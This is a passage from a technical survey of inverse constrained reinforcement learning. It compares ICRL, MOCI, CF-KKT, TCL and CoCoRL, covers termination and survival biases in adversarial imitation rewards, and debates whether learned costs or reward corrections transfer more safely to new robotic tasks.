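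*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post about the same method, describes a trial in Duckietown, a small-scale environment for autonomous driving. The known reward was for speed, and the learner had to infer from an automated expert that it should stay in the right-hand lane. Over three seeds and 4 million simulated steps, IRL without the known reward mostly stayed in lane but made little progress. Reinforcement learning on speed alone drove forward but often left its lane. Simple ICRL drove about as far and, on the larger of two tracks, spent nearly twice as much time in lane. A policy from the best seed then completed a few turns on a real robot. The trial supports learning a correction to a known reward, but it included no Lagrangian method, so it can't show whether the multiplier would have helped.

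Some later work keeps the constrained policy step. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* does so with a cost limit that the user chooses. *ILCL* (2025) searches for logical rules about the order of events and trains its policies with a Lagrangian version of SAC. A trajectory either satisfies such a rule or breaks it, so the rule has no scale that could absorb λ.

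### Inferring the reward and the constraint together

Hugessen and colleagues' method requires the task reward in advance. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* relaxes this requirement. Its method, MOCI, infers both the experts' preferences and their shared hard constraints from an unlabelled mixture of demonstrations by several types of expert. Each type's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the kind of terrain, and the user must specify the number of types.

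MOCI uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing who produced each trajectory and refitting the model:

1. Compute the probability that each type produced each trajectory. If a trajectory has probability 0.08 under one type and 0.02 under another, and both types are equally common, the probabilities are 80% and 20%.
2. Adjust each type's reward weights by maximum-entropy IRL, counting every trajectory in proportion to these probabilities.
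3. Among the states that no demonstration visits, forbid the one that most increases the likelihood of all the data. Continue until the gain falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the likelihood settles.

The third step is Scobee and Sastry's greedy search with several reward functions instead of one. MOCI gets the reward from IRL and keeps the constraint as a separate list of forbidden states, whereas Hugessen and colleagues merge the two. MOCI needs no multiplier because its model assigns zero probability to any trajectory through a forbidden state.

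The MOCI experiments used small grids with grass, rocks and impassable water. One type of expert preferred grass and the other rocks, and each type contributed 10 trajectories. MOCI recovered both preferences and, in the illustrated example, marked the water as forbidden. On a 5-by-5 grid, its constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method derived from Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for ICRL. One wrong cell out of 25 adds 0.04, so MOCI made less than one mistake per grid on average. It took more than twice as long as the maximum-likelihood method but ran about 13 times as fast as ICRL.

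The paper's ablation makes it doubtful that modelling several types of expert explains this lead. Across 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI had an average error of 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with a single type fitted to the same mixed data, with standard deviations above 0.03 in both cases. Precision and recall also barely changed. Two types fit the demonstrations slightly better, but one type still did far better than the baselines. Something else must explain most of the gap, possibly because MOCI can fit its reward to the data while the baselines must use the reward they are given.

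MOCI also forbids some harmless cells that neither type of expert had reason to visit. The threshold limits these false constraints, as it does in Scobee and Sastry's search. The highest of the four thresholds tested gave the fewest false constraints, but the researchers warn that too high a threshold misses real ones. The rate of false constraints rose slightly as the grid grew from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 with the number of demonstrations fixed at 20.

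When the reward must also be learned, it is again unclear whether an expert avoids something because they dislike it or because it is forbidden. In the published example, MOCI gave water a negative weight in both experts' rewards and also marked it as forbidden, so the rewards and the constraint overlapped in explaining why the experts avoided it. To separate the two, MOCI relies on the assumption that preferences apply to types of terrain and constraints apply to individual cells.

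## What a function that can only forbid is unable to express

Hugessen and colleagues' choice to keep the learned cost positive looks severe, because it appears to rule out every bonus. By itself, though, it rules out almost nothing. (The calculations in this section are the author's own, except where they carry a source's name.)

### Subtracting a constant

Take any bounded reward f(s, a) whose largest value is M, and let every episode last exactly T steps. The function g = f − M is never positive, so it satisfies the forbid-only restriction. Its expected total is

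J(π, g) = J(π, f) − MT.

The last term is the same for every policy, so g ranks policies exactly as f does. With discounting, the constant becomes M(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) and the ranking still holds. f and g also give the same trajectory distribution under the maximum-entropy model, because the shift multiplies every trajectory's weight, and therefore Z, by the same factor.

In the commuting example, a bonus of 5 minutes for the long road raises it from −14 to −9, making it the best choice, ahead of the short road at −10 and the coastal road at −30. Subtracting 5 from all three gives −14, −15 and −35. The gaps are unchanged, but the bonus has become a 5-minute penalty on both the short road and the coastal road.

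The same conversion works for GAIL. If the training code keeps D below 0.99, the bonus −log(1 − D) never exceeds 4.6, and subtracting 4.6 turns it into a penalty. On tasks of fixed length, rewarding resemblance to the expert therefore leads to the same policy as penalising the lack of it.

### When episodes can end early

Many tasks stop when a robot reaches its goal or falls over, and most implementations count a reward of zero from then on. Subtracting M from the reward at every step then lowers the total for a long episode more than for a short one, so the shift changes which policy is best. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two resulting biases. Always-positive rewards cause survival bias, because the learner gains by prolonging the episode, and always-negative rewards cause termination bias, because it gains by ending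 the episode.

Three common ways of turning a discriminator's output into a reward differ in exactly this respect:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), as in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 everywhere. Under GAIL's reward, staying upright for 1,000 steps earns 693 and falling after 10 steps earns 6.9. Under log D, the totals are −693 and −6.9, so the learner does best by falling as soon as it can. AIRL's reward is zero in both cases.

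AIRL's reward is neutral only once the learner matches the expert. With an ideal discriminator, the reward equals log(ρ_E / ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1. Its average over the learner's own samples is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ_π to ρ_E, which is negative until the two measures coincide. Early in training, the learner is therefore penalized on average at each step, and it can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

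*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) documented these biases soon after GAIL and AIRL appeared. In its three-state example, an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and can then either enter the goal, which ends the episode, or go back. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while a learner that goes back once needs four. The ideal discriminator for this learner outputs 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move into the goal and 0 for the step back, so GAIL's rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0 with natural logarithms (the paper uses base 10). With γ = 0.99, the direct route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice and discounting reduces its final reward only slightly more.

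In their experiments, the bias helped on one task and hurt on another. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. With GAIL's reward and an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5, the learner used no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. On a simulated robot arm that had to finish as quickly as possible, the same form of reward failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

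Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. This also makes the constant-shift argument work. If the shift continues after the end, a survival bonus of 1 per step becomes a single penalty of γ/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, which is 99 at γ = 0.99. A forbid-only function can therefore replace a survival bonus, but only if it can penalize the ending.

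A further objection appears in the documentation of `imitation`, a software library for these algorithms. A hand-written stopping rule reveals so much about the task that, on standard tests such as CartPole, a method only has to learn the sign of the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues' correction lets every algorithm exploit this information equally, but does not remove it. By default, the library therefore does not allow GAIL or AIRL to be trained on episodes of variable length. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the bias in a pair of three-state tasks that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1. An algorithm that favours long episodes regardless of the data will do well when each step earns +1 and badly when each step earns −1.

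*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared GAIL's reward, AIRL's reward and log D with otherwise identical settings. AIRL's reward did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps. But AIRL's reward and log D both did poorly on MinAtar, a set of small arcade games without a fixed length. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably because both rewards are mostly negative, which encourages the learner to end the game. Early termination can also be a problem with ordinary rewards. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move using human motion data, adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage it.

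In GAIL-Constraint, the policy maximises r + log ζ, where the learned term, log ζ, is always negative. When the learner matches the expert, ζ is 1/2, so this term subtracts 0.69 from the reward at each step. If the task reward averages 0.5 per step, the learner loses 0.19 per step, or 193 over 1,000 steps, even though it is behaving correctly. A fatal move with ζ = 0.01 subtracts only 4.6, so the learner does better by ending the episode at once. The problem would not show up if the task reward were above 0.69 per step. It also doesn't show up when episodes have a fixed length, so Anwar and colleagues' comparison could not have detected it on HalfCheetah.

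A feasibility network trained as in ICRL can avoid this bias, because its regulariser pulls ζ toward 1 on behaviour that the expert and learner share. The expert's route then incurs no penalty, so ending the episode early would not reduce the penalty for a learner following that route.

### Two allowed routes

Suppose an expert can take route A or route B. Both are allowed and earn the same task reward, but the expert takes A on 90% of trips and B on 10%. The maximum-entropy model with a hard constraint predicts an even split, because two allowed trajectories with equal reward have equal probability. Banning B doesn't help, because the model would then assign zero probability to the trips the expert took along B.

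A reward learner, by contrast, can express a preference for route A over route B. With β = 1, it adds log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the reward of A, which makes A nine times as likely as B.

A soft feasibility network can fit the same data. In Anwar and colleagues' model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ), so ζ = 1 on A and ζ = 1/9 on B also gives 90% and 10%. The penalty log ζ on B is −2.2, and subtracting 2.2 from both routes turns the reward learner's bonus on A into this same penalty. These values of ζ represent the preference exactly, but they are easy to misread. Liu and colleagues describe ζ as the probability that an action is safe, which would make route B 89% likely to be unsafe, although the expert uses it regularly and nothing is wrong with it.

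The regulariser doesn't necessarily correct this. If it has weight δ = 0.5 and is averaged over samples like the other terms, ζ on route B settles at about 0.13 instead of 0.11. With δ above about two thirds, a network that starts at ζ = 1 stays there, and the model goes back to predicting an even split. In this example, the learned ζ therefore either nearly forbids route B or doesn't reflect the preference at all.

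### What makes the restriction bind

The sign restriction limits what c can express when it is combined with other requirements, above all that the expert's own behaviour have zero cost. Subtracting M gives the expert a positive cost at every step where f is below its maximum. If c has to be zero on every pair the expert visits, this shift is ruled out, and c cannot rank one thing the expert did above another. Routes A and B both have zero cost, so the model cannot represent the preference between them. The squared penalty that Hugessen and colleagues place on the expert's costs pushes them towards zero but does not force them to be zero.

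A hard threshold removes the intermediate values that let a soft network encode preferences. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), by Glen Chou and colleagues, argues that an explicit unsafe set is more useful than a softened penalty in safety-critical settings. But applying a threshold after training can make matters worse, because rounding ζ at 0.5 moves route B from nearly forbidden to forbidden. The threshold is safe only if training has already kept the expert's behaviour on the allowed side.

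The task reward r also has to be accurate. The learned function cannot rank permitted behaviour, so only r can give the learner a goal, and the method has to represent any goal missing from r as a prohibition. Suppose the driver takes the long road to drop a child at nursery. If r counts only minutes, the method can explain this choice only by inferring that the short road is forbidden. A reward learner could instead add a bonus for stopping at the nursery, although the commuting data alone would not show that this explanation was better.

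Under these requirements, a forbid-only function can still copy one expert by banning everything outside the demonstrations. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the demonstrations cover every state the expert reaches, only the expert's policy remains. A preference for few constraints counts against this solution, as do demonstrations of other tasks.

Scobee and Sastry's threshold and Anwar and colleagues' regulariser both favour few constraints, but neither directly tests whether the expert had a reason to want the behaviour a constraint would forbid.

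### Forbidding only what would have paid better

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds that test into the training data. Its method, CF-KKT, treats unseen behaviour as evidence of a constraint only if it would have received a higher reward than the expert's behaviour. In the commuting example, the 10-minute road meets this condition and becomes an example of forbidden behaviour, but the 30-minute coastal road does not. Routes A and B have equal rewards, so the method does not treat either one as forbidden just because the expert took the other.

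The constraint is a network ĉ(s, a) that can output any number, where positive means forbidden. CF-KKT first fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's recorded transitions, then creates alternatives as follows:

1. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's actions to produce 64 alternative action sequences, and run each through the learned dynamics.
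3. Score each alternative by its reward over those steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come from where it ends up.
4. Keep the alternatives that score higher than the expert's own actions do in the same model.
5. Train the network so that the average ĉ along each of these alternatives exceeds a positive margin.

A short lemma justifies the fourth step. If the expert's trajectory is the best of all allowed ones, every alternative that scores higher must break the constraint at some point. Otherwise, joining that alternative to the best allowed continuation would produce an allowed trajectory better than the expert's. The lemma assumes exact dynamics and exact values, whereas the method estimates both. Zhang and colleagues checked the selected alternatives against the true constraints and found that, on every task, at least 92% contained a violation.

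The rest of the loss applies to the expert's transitions and is based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. If the expert could gain reward by changing an action slightly, either the dynamics or a constraint whose boundary the expert has reached must be preventing that change. One term penalises violations of this condition. Others penalise positive values of ĉ on expert data, penalise a nonzero multiplier where the expert is far from the boundary, and keep ĉ close to zero so that the network does not label all expert behaviour as safe by a wide margin. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but training on them was numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that treats each transition separately.

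They tested the method on five simulated robots with hidden limits on speed, joint movement or position. To see how much the learned constraint forbids, they applied it to a separate set of recordings from imperfect policies and measured the share of transitions it allows:

| Task and hidden limit | True constraint | Better alternatives only | KKT terms only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
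| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

Training with better-scoring alternatives alone led the network to forbid everything. It often ranked unsafe states above safe ones, but nothing in the training determined where to place the boundary. Training with the KKT terms alone made the network too permissive on four of the five tasks. Combining the two gave an average error of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the alternatives alone and 23 for the KKT terms alone.

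However, the full method forbids too much on all five tasks. One possible cause is the fifth step above, which raises the average ĉ along a whole alternative even though the lemma guarantees only one violation. On Hopper, about a quarter of the states in the selected alternatives were safe, the highest share of any task, and the learned constraint allowed only about half of what it should have. Selecting better-scoring alternatives makes the ban more selective but does not fully prevent it from covering safe states.

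The method looks better in tests on four two-dimensional mazes. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns constraints from fixed data sets. But the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as unsafe for every method, so the comparison measures whether a method puts the constraint in the right place, not whether it forbids too much.

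Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the robot recordings after removing the transitions that each learned constraint rejected. The next table gives the number of violating steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps, averaged over 10 seeds. In the last two columns, a network fitted to the task reward replaces the exact formula.

| Task and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT, learned reward | CF-KKT, learned reward with matched gradients |
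|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the exact reward, CF-KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. It earned more reward on the joint-speed and Hopper tasks and less on the other three. ICSDICE had the advantage of learning its constraint from 200,000 additional transitions, some of them unsafe, while CF-KKT learned its own from the expert's data alone. Both methods used the additional transitions to train the final policy.

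The last two columns show how much CF-KKT depends on the task reward. Replacing the exact reward with a learned approximation raised violations on all five tasks, and on two of them CF-KKT did worse than ICSDICE. The KKT terms use the gradient of the reward with respect to the action, which an approximation can get wrong even if it predicts rewards accurately. Training the approximation to match the true gradients as well reduced violations on every task, but on three of the five they remained well above their levels with the exact reward. This training requires the true reward function, so it does not help a user who lacks one.

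## The case for explicit constraints: safety when the task changes

On the training task, a penalty that is just large enough produces the same behaviour as a ban. The two can differ when the learned function is reused on a new task, where breaking the rule may earn more reward. Yue and colleagues base their case for explicit constraints on this difference. They compare two ways to explain an expert whose task reward r is known. The first, a general form of Hugessen and colleagues' approach, finds a reward correction Δr that makes the expert optimal under r + Δr. The second finds a cost function that makes the expert optimal in a constrained problem. They argue that corrections are easier to learn but costs are safer to transfer to a new task.

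### A penalty that the next task can outbid

The main example has two paths to a goal. In the source environment, where the learning takes place, the unsafe path runs through a forbidden state and has a reward of 2, while the safe path has a reward of 1. The expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.5 on the forbidden state lowers the unsafe path's reward to 0.5, which makes the expert's choice optimal. In the target environment, the unsafe path has a reward of 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe path's reward only to 1, so the agent goes through the forbidden state. A hard constraint on that state would block the unsafe path whatever its reward.

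The correction fails because it is too small. Any penalty above 1 is consistent with the expert's behavior in the source, and any penalty above 2 would also have kept the agent safe in the target. If task rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a penalty above R_max/(1 − γ) on every forbidden state-action pair would work for any task that leaves the agent a safe way to continue, because no later reward could outweigh it. Yue and colleagues do not consider this option, and ordinary training doesn't produce such a penalty. A learned penalty tends to stop growing once the learner avoids the forbidden pair, so its final size reflects how much reward the violation would have earned in the source.

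A grid example in the paper's appendix shows that a small change to the task can be enough to send the agent through a forbidden cell. The grid has two columns and five rows, and the discount factor γ is 0.7. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column, a goal at the top of that column gives a reward of 10, and the cell halfway up is forbidden. Just below the forbidden cell, the agent can go up through it or turn right and go around. With a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell, going up has a value of −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and going right has a value of 2.401, so the agent goes around. In the target task, the goal gives 20 and moves from four of the cells sometimes don't go as intended. Going up then has a value of 6.8 and going right 4.046, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

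The larger reward would have been enough even without the unreliable moves, since going right would then be worth only 4.802. The correction of −3 fails once the goal's reward is slightly more than 12.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The formal argument uses the expert's advantage function, computed from the task reward alone. If an action the expert never takes has a positive advantage, it would have earned more reward, so something must forbid it, and a feasible cost function has to assign it a higher cost than the expert's behaviour. If its advantage is zero or negative, the expert had no reason to take it, and a feasible cost function must not assign it a higher cost. Zhang and colleagues later built much the same test into their training data.

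Yue and colleagues then assume that at least one state-action pair has a positive advantage over the expert's behaviour in both the source and the target. They state in Lemma 5.2 that, under a hard constraint, the learned cost prevents the agent from choosing any such pair in the target. The learned cost of each pair is positive and the budget is zero, so any policy that gives the action some probability exceeds the budget. This argument doesn't use the target's reward, so the action remains forbidden even if the target gives a higher reward for it.

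However, the guarantee covers only the overlap. Suppose the coastal road in the commuting example is also closed. At 30 minutes, that route was always too slow to be worth taking, so the driver's trips contain no evidence of the closure. If a new task rewards sea views, the learned cost won't prevent the driver from taking the closed road.

The proof also assumes that the cost falls on the forbidden pair itself. The definition of a feasible cost only requires the pair to lead to a higher total cost, which may come from a later state. If the dynamics change, the action may no longer lead to that state.

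Theorem 5.3 gives conditions under which a correction fails. In the source, no action has a higher corrected value than the expert's. The new reward, dynamics and expert behaviour in the target change these values. If the forbidden action then has a higher value than every permitted action, the agent will choose it. In the grid example, the expert's action led by 0.501 in the source and trailed by 2.754 in the target. The theorem comes close to restating what failure means, so it shows that corrections can fail but not how often they do.

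Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a constraint that blocks everything outside the expert's trajectories is also safe. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound how much reward a policy can lose by using a transferred cost. The bound assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that the policy keeps exploring every permitted state. It is tighter when the two environments have similar dynamics and the learned cost is accurate.

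In practice the bound is very loose. One of its error terms is divided by a constant that contains the factor exp(−2R/(α(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and α is the weight on the policy's entropy. With R = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is e^−200, so the bound is informative only if that error is practically zero.

### Soft constraints bring the size back in

With a budget of zero, any positive cost bans a state-action pair, so the size of the cost doesn't matter. Under a soft constraint the size does matter, because a policy can still visit a pair with a positive cost if it does so rarely, or late enough for discounting to shrink the cost below the budget.

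A cost function still has an advantage over a correction here, because whether a policy stays within its budget doesn't depend on the task reward. Yue and colleagues tested this on a gridworld with a budget of 0.015 by raising the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The learned cost kept the agent safe at every reward tested, while the correction did so only up to 1.4.

A change in dynamics can also make the learned cost fail. In another of their examples, entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, leaving out a discount factor that applies to both. A learned cost of 0.85 explains the expert's detour as well as the true cost does, because both exceed 0.8. In the target environment, the move into the cell succeeds only nine times in ten, so the expected learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, while the expected true cost is 0.9, which still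 exceeds it. The agent therefore takes the forbidden route because the learned cost was too small, as the correction was in the first example.

### The price in samples

The available bounds suggest that costs take more data to learn than corrections. Yue and colleagues assume the learner can query a simulator at any state-action pair and receive a next state and an expert action. The number of queries sufficient for a given accuracy grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for corrections and 1/(1 − γ)⁶ for costs. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is about 11 at γ = 0.7, 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

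The extra samples are needed to estimate the expert's advantage function, since the learner must identify which unused actions would have earned more reward. The sample bound for costs also grows with the inverse square of the smallest nonzero advantage. If a forbidden shortcut saves half as much time, the bound roughly quadruples.

However, these are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a cost takes 100 times as many samples at γ = 0.9. They also bound different errors, one in a set of corrections and the other in a set of costs.

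### The transfer experiments

Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 7-by-7 gridworlds with hard constraints, using 3 seeds. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 in the source environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four targets. The agent moved at random 5% of the time in the source environments and 10% of the time in the targets. The corrections converged faster in the source but led to unsafe policies in the targets. With the learned costs, violations in the targets fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

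The corrections ranged from about −0.4 to 0.2, which suited a goal worth 1 but was small relative to the new goals, worth up to 15. For an agent under a hard constraint, multiplying every task reward by 15 does not change the task, because the permitted paths keep the same ranking. With unchanged dynamics, multiplying the correction by 15 as well would have restored the expert's behaviour exactly. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the scale of the reward changes but the weight on the correction stays fixed.

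The only continuous test used the HalfCheetah robot, with positions behind x = −3 forbidden. In the target, Yue and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations. They learned the correction with IRL-Base, Hugessen and colleagues' simpler method. It eliminated violations in the source sooner than ICRL did, but failed to prevent them in the target, where the ICRL cost did better. These changes are more realistic than a fifteenfold reward, but the result rests on one robot and 3 seeds. Because the reward and the observations changed together, it is also unclear which change caused the failure.

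### Reusing a penalty with a new multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues had already answered this objection. Their method removes the multiplier during learning, but they argue that the learned penalty equals the cost from a Lagrangian method up to a constant factor, so a user can still treat it as a cost in the next task and tune a new multiplier λ for it.

The two-path example supports them. The table compares the correction of −1.5 with a cost of 1 on the forbidden state, where the cost's multiplier settled at 1.5 in the source. It shows two ways of using each in the target.

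| Learned in the source | Old weight kept | New λ with a budget of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of −1.5 | unsafe path wins, 1 to 0.5 | safe path wins once λ exceeds 1.33 |
| Cost of 1, with λ = 1.5 | unsafe path wins, 1 to 0.5 | safe path wins once λ exceeds 2 |

The cost and the correction both fail with a frozen multiplier, and they are equally safe with a new one. With hard constraints, then, much of the dispute is about how the learned function is used. Yue and colleagues use a constrained solver for the cost in the target task but simply add the correction to the new reward. They didn't test a correction reused as a cost.

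Some of the disagreement does concern what is learned. Under their definition, a feasible cost cannot make an action costlier than the expert's behaviour if that action would have earned no more reward. A feasible correction has no such limit, so it may also penalise harmless alternatives, and a new λ would then enforce those penalties. But a trained feasibility network doesn't necessarily respect this limit either. Equivalence up to a constant factor describes which functions can solve the learning problem, but two training runs may still end with different solutions.

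### Why the reused function must never reward

The reply also depends on the forbid-only restriction. Suppose the learner had explained the expert's behavior with a bonus of 1.5 on the safe path instead of a penalty on the forbidden state. In the source, the safe path would score 2.5 and the unsafe one 2, so the bonus would explain the behavior equally well. As a cost, the bonus becomes −1.5 on the safe path and 0 on the unsafe path, so the unsafe path stays within a budget of zero. λ never has to rise, and in the target the agent collects 2.5 by going through the forbidden state.

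Adding 1.5 to every path's cost would remove the negative value, as in the constant shift discussed earlier. The safe path would then cost 0, while the unsafe path and any path that did not exist in the source would cost 1.5. If the target added a third path that was safe and faster, the agent could not use it. The shift makes no difference on the training task, but on a new task it forbids paths that previously only lacked a bonus.

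Bonuses, or negative costs, can also offset violations. Suppose the forbidden state has a cost of 1.5 and a harmless state has a cost of −0.5. An agent that visits the harmless state three times can then pass through the forbidden state once and finish with a total cost of zero. This cannot happen if every cost is non-negative.

The expert's own behaviour must also have zero cost, or it would exceed a budget of zero. IRL-Plus, the better of Hugessen and colleagues' two methods, meets both conditions only approximately. Before reusing its penalty, a user could set negative values to zero and allow a small positive budget. Hugessen and colleagues' main experiments do not test such reuse, so the evidence has to come from other work.

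### From one robot to another

Anwar and colleagues ran the first such test on a neural constraint. They took the networks trained on the simulated Ant, where positions behind x = −3 were forbidden, and applied them to an Ant with two legs disabled and to Point, a simple robot that earns reward by circling counter-clockwise at a distance of 10 from the origin. Because Point has a different body, they retrained the constraint network for that test on the Ant's x and y coordinates alone.

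They transferred ICRL's feasibility network and the networks from both baselines, the binary classifier and GAIL-Constraint. They then trained the new robot on its own reward with a new multiplier on the learned cost, as Hugessen and colleagues recommend. Only the ICRL network brought the robots to the expert's level of reward. With either baseline's network, the robots had zero violations but earned less than an agent trained with no constraint, even though that agent's episodes ended as soon as it crossed the line. The baselines must therefore have prevented a great deal of useful movement.

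Changing λ can't help if the network forbids the wrong state-action pairs. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the baselines constrained too many pairs.

The transfer test may have made this worse by replacing GAIL-Constraint's fixed penalty, log ζ, with a cost of 1 − ζ and a budget of zero. Under that budget, even the expert's own route costs too much, so λ keeps rising, as it does with the binary classifier. The result is evidence against reusing a discriminator's raw output as a cost, but not against reusing every penalty learned without a multiplier.

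*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) repeated both transfers with 10 seeds. Its method uses a version of the maximum-entropy model designed for environments with random transitions. The cost is a weighted sum of features, c(s, a) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(s, a), where a neural network computes the features φ_i. The weights λ_i are Lagrange multipliers, which the algorithm resets to zero whenever they turn negative. A sigmoid keeps the features positive, so the learned cost can penalize behavior but never reward it.

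This method has no separate multiplier on the cost during learning. The policy trains on r − c, and the algorithm adjusts the weights and features directly, much as Hugessen and colleagues later proposed. To transfer the result to new robots, Baert and colleagues treated it as a cost and trained the robots with a constrained algorithm. Their cost transferred slightly better than the one from Anwar and colleagues' ICRL. This supports the reply fairly directly, because a penalty with its weight built in worked as a constraint on two new robots. Baert and colleagues, however, present their experiments as evidence that ordinary IRL is unsuitable for learning constraints.

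GAIL-Constraint again transferred badly. In these tests it did far worse than the new method on both violations and reward, whereas Anwar and colleagues had found no violations. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the claim that discriminators tend to be overly restrictive rests on one set of runs. The probabilistic variant of ICRL did about as poorly as GAIL-Constraint, so learning an explicit constraint does not guarantee that it will transfer.

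### Separating the constraint from the task

When a learned constraint absorbs part of the task, it can get in the way of the next one. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to prevent this by learning the task reward and the constraint together. Their method, called transferable constraint learning (TCL), first uses IRL to infer the expert's total reward and then splits it in two:

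r_total = r_task + r_rest.

The user specifies which features the task reward may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. TCL then looks for the task reward that depends only on these features and whose policy is closest to the policy for the total reward, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The task reward therefore accounts for as much of the behaviour as it can, and the constraint accounts only for the rest.

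To apply the constraint to a new task, Jang and colleagues use −r_rest as a cost, add the new task's reward and tune a new λ. They set the cost limit to the highest value found anywhere in the demonstrations, so the expert's behaviour need not have zero cost.

The method does not restrict the sign of r_rest, so the limit is important. The paper says the cost should stay below the limit at every step, which would prevent a bonus at one step from offsetting a violation at another. But its optimisation problem constrains only the expected cost, so an agent could in principle offset a violation with low costs elsewhere.

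In the main simulated test of TCL and five other methods, a tray had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. Each method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then had to carry new objects between new positions. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials. With new objects, its lead over ICRL, the next best method, reached 72%. ICRL did much better when the start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations, and its success rate fell sharply with new objects. GAIL-Constraint and a similar method based on AIRL consistently had the lowest success rates.

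A separate test on 100 simple reaching tasks suggests why. Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each learned constraint correlated with the true task reward, and found a correlation close to zero for TCL and a high one for the other methods, whose constraints still contained part of the original task. Such a constraint would push the agent toward old goals as well as away from forbidden states. TCL's constraint also correlated more strongly with the true constraint than the other methods' constraints did.

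Using the method, a real robot arm learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far. In a second trial, the arm moved a ball along a new curved wall at the right distance.

These results also support Hugessen and colleagues' reply, since IRL first inferred the constraint as part of a reward, and the constraint then worked with a new multiplier. But the results do not separate the effect of the new multiplier from that of the decomposition. ICRL's constraint was explicit from the start and still did much worse with new objects, which suggests that the decomposition mattered a great deal.

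### Several tasks and several limits

The reply of Hugessen and colleagues works best for hard constraints, where any sufficiently large λ will do. Lindner and colleagues studied the harder case of soft constraints shared by several demonstrators with different rewards. Their method, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that if two policies respect a limit on expected cost, any random mixture of them does too. Instead of fitting a penalty, it treats a policy as safe if its average feature values match those of some mixture of the demonstrated policies. Given a new reward, it searches this set for the best policy. The demonstrators must be safe but need not be optimal, and the method doesn't need their rewards.

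In the gridworlds, CoCoRL consistently learned safe policies over 100 seeds, whether or not the goals or the dynamics changed. None of the three versions of IRL tested against it learned safe policies, including the learner with known rewards and one shared penalty.

A second set of tests used a driving simulator. The methods learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which the reward also penalised, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task. Violations became substantially more frequent when the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size, the failure that Yue and colleagues later analysed.

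CoCoRL was also safe in the driving tests, though partly because the car stopped before the junction and earned no reward when the optimiser found no policy in the safe set. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards reliably.

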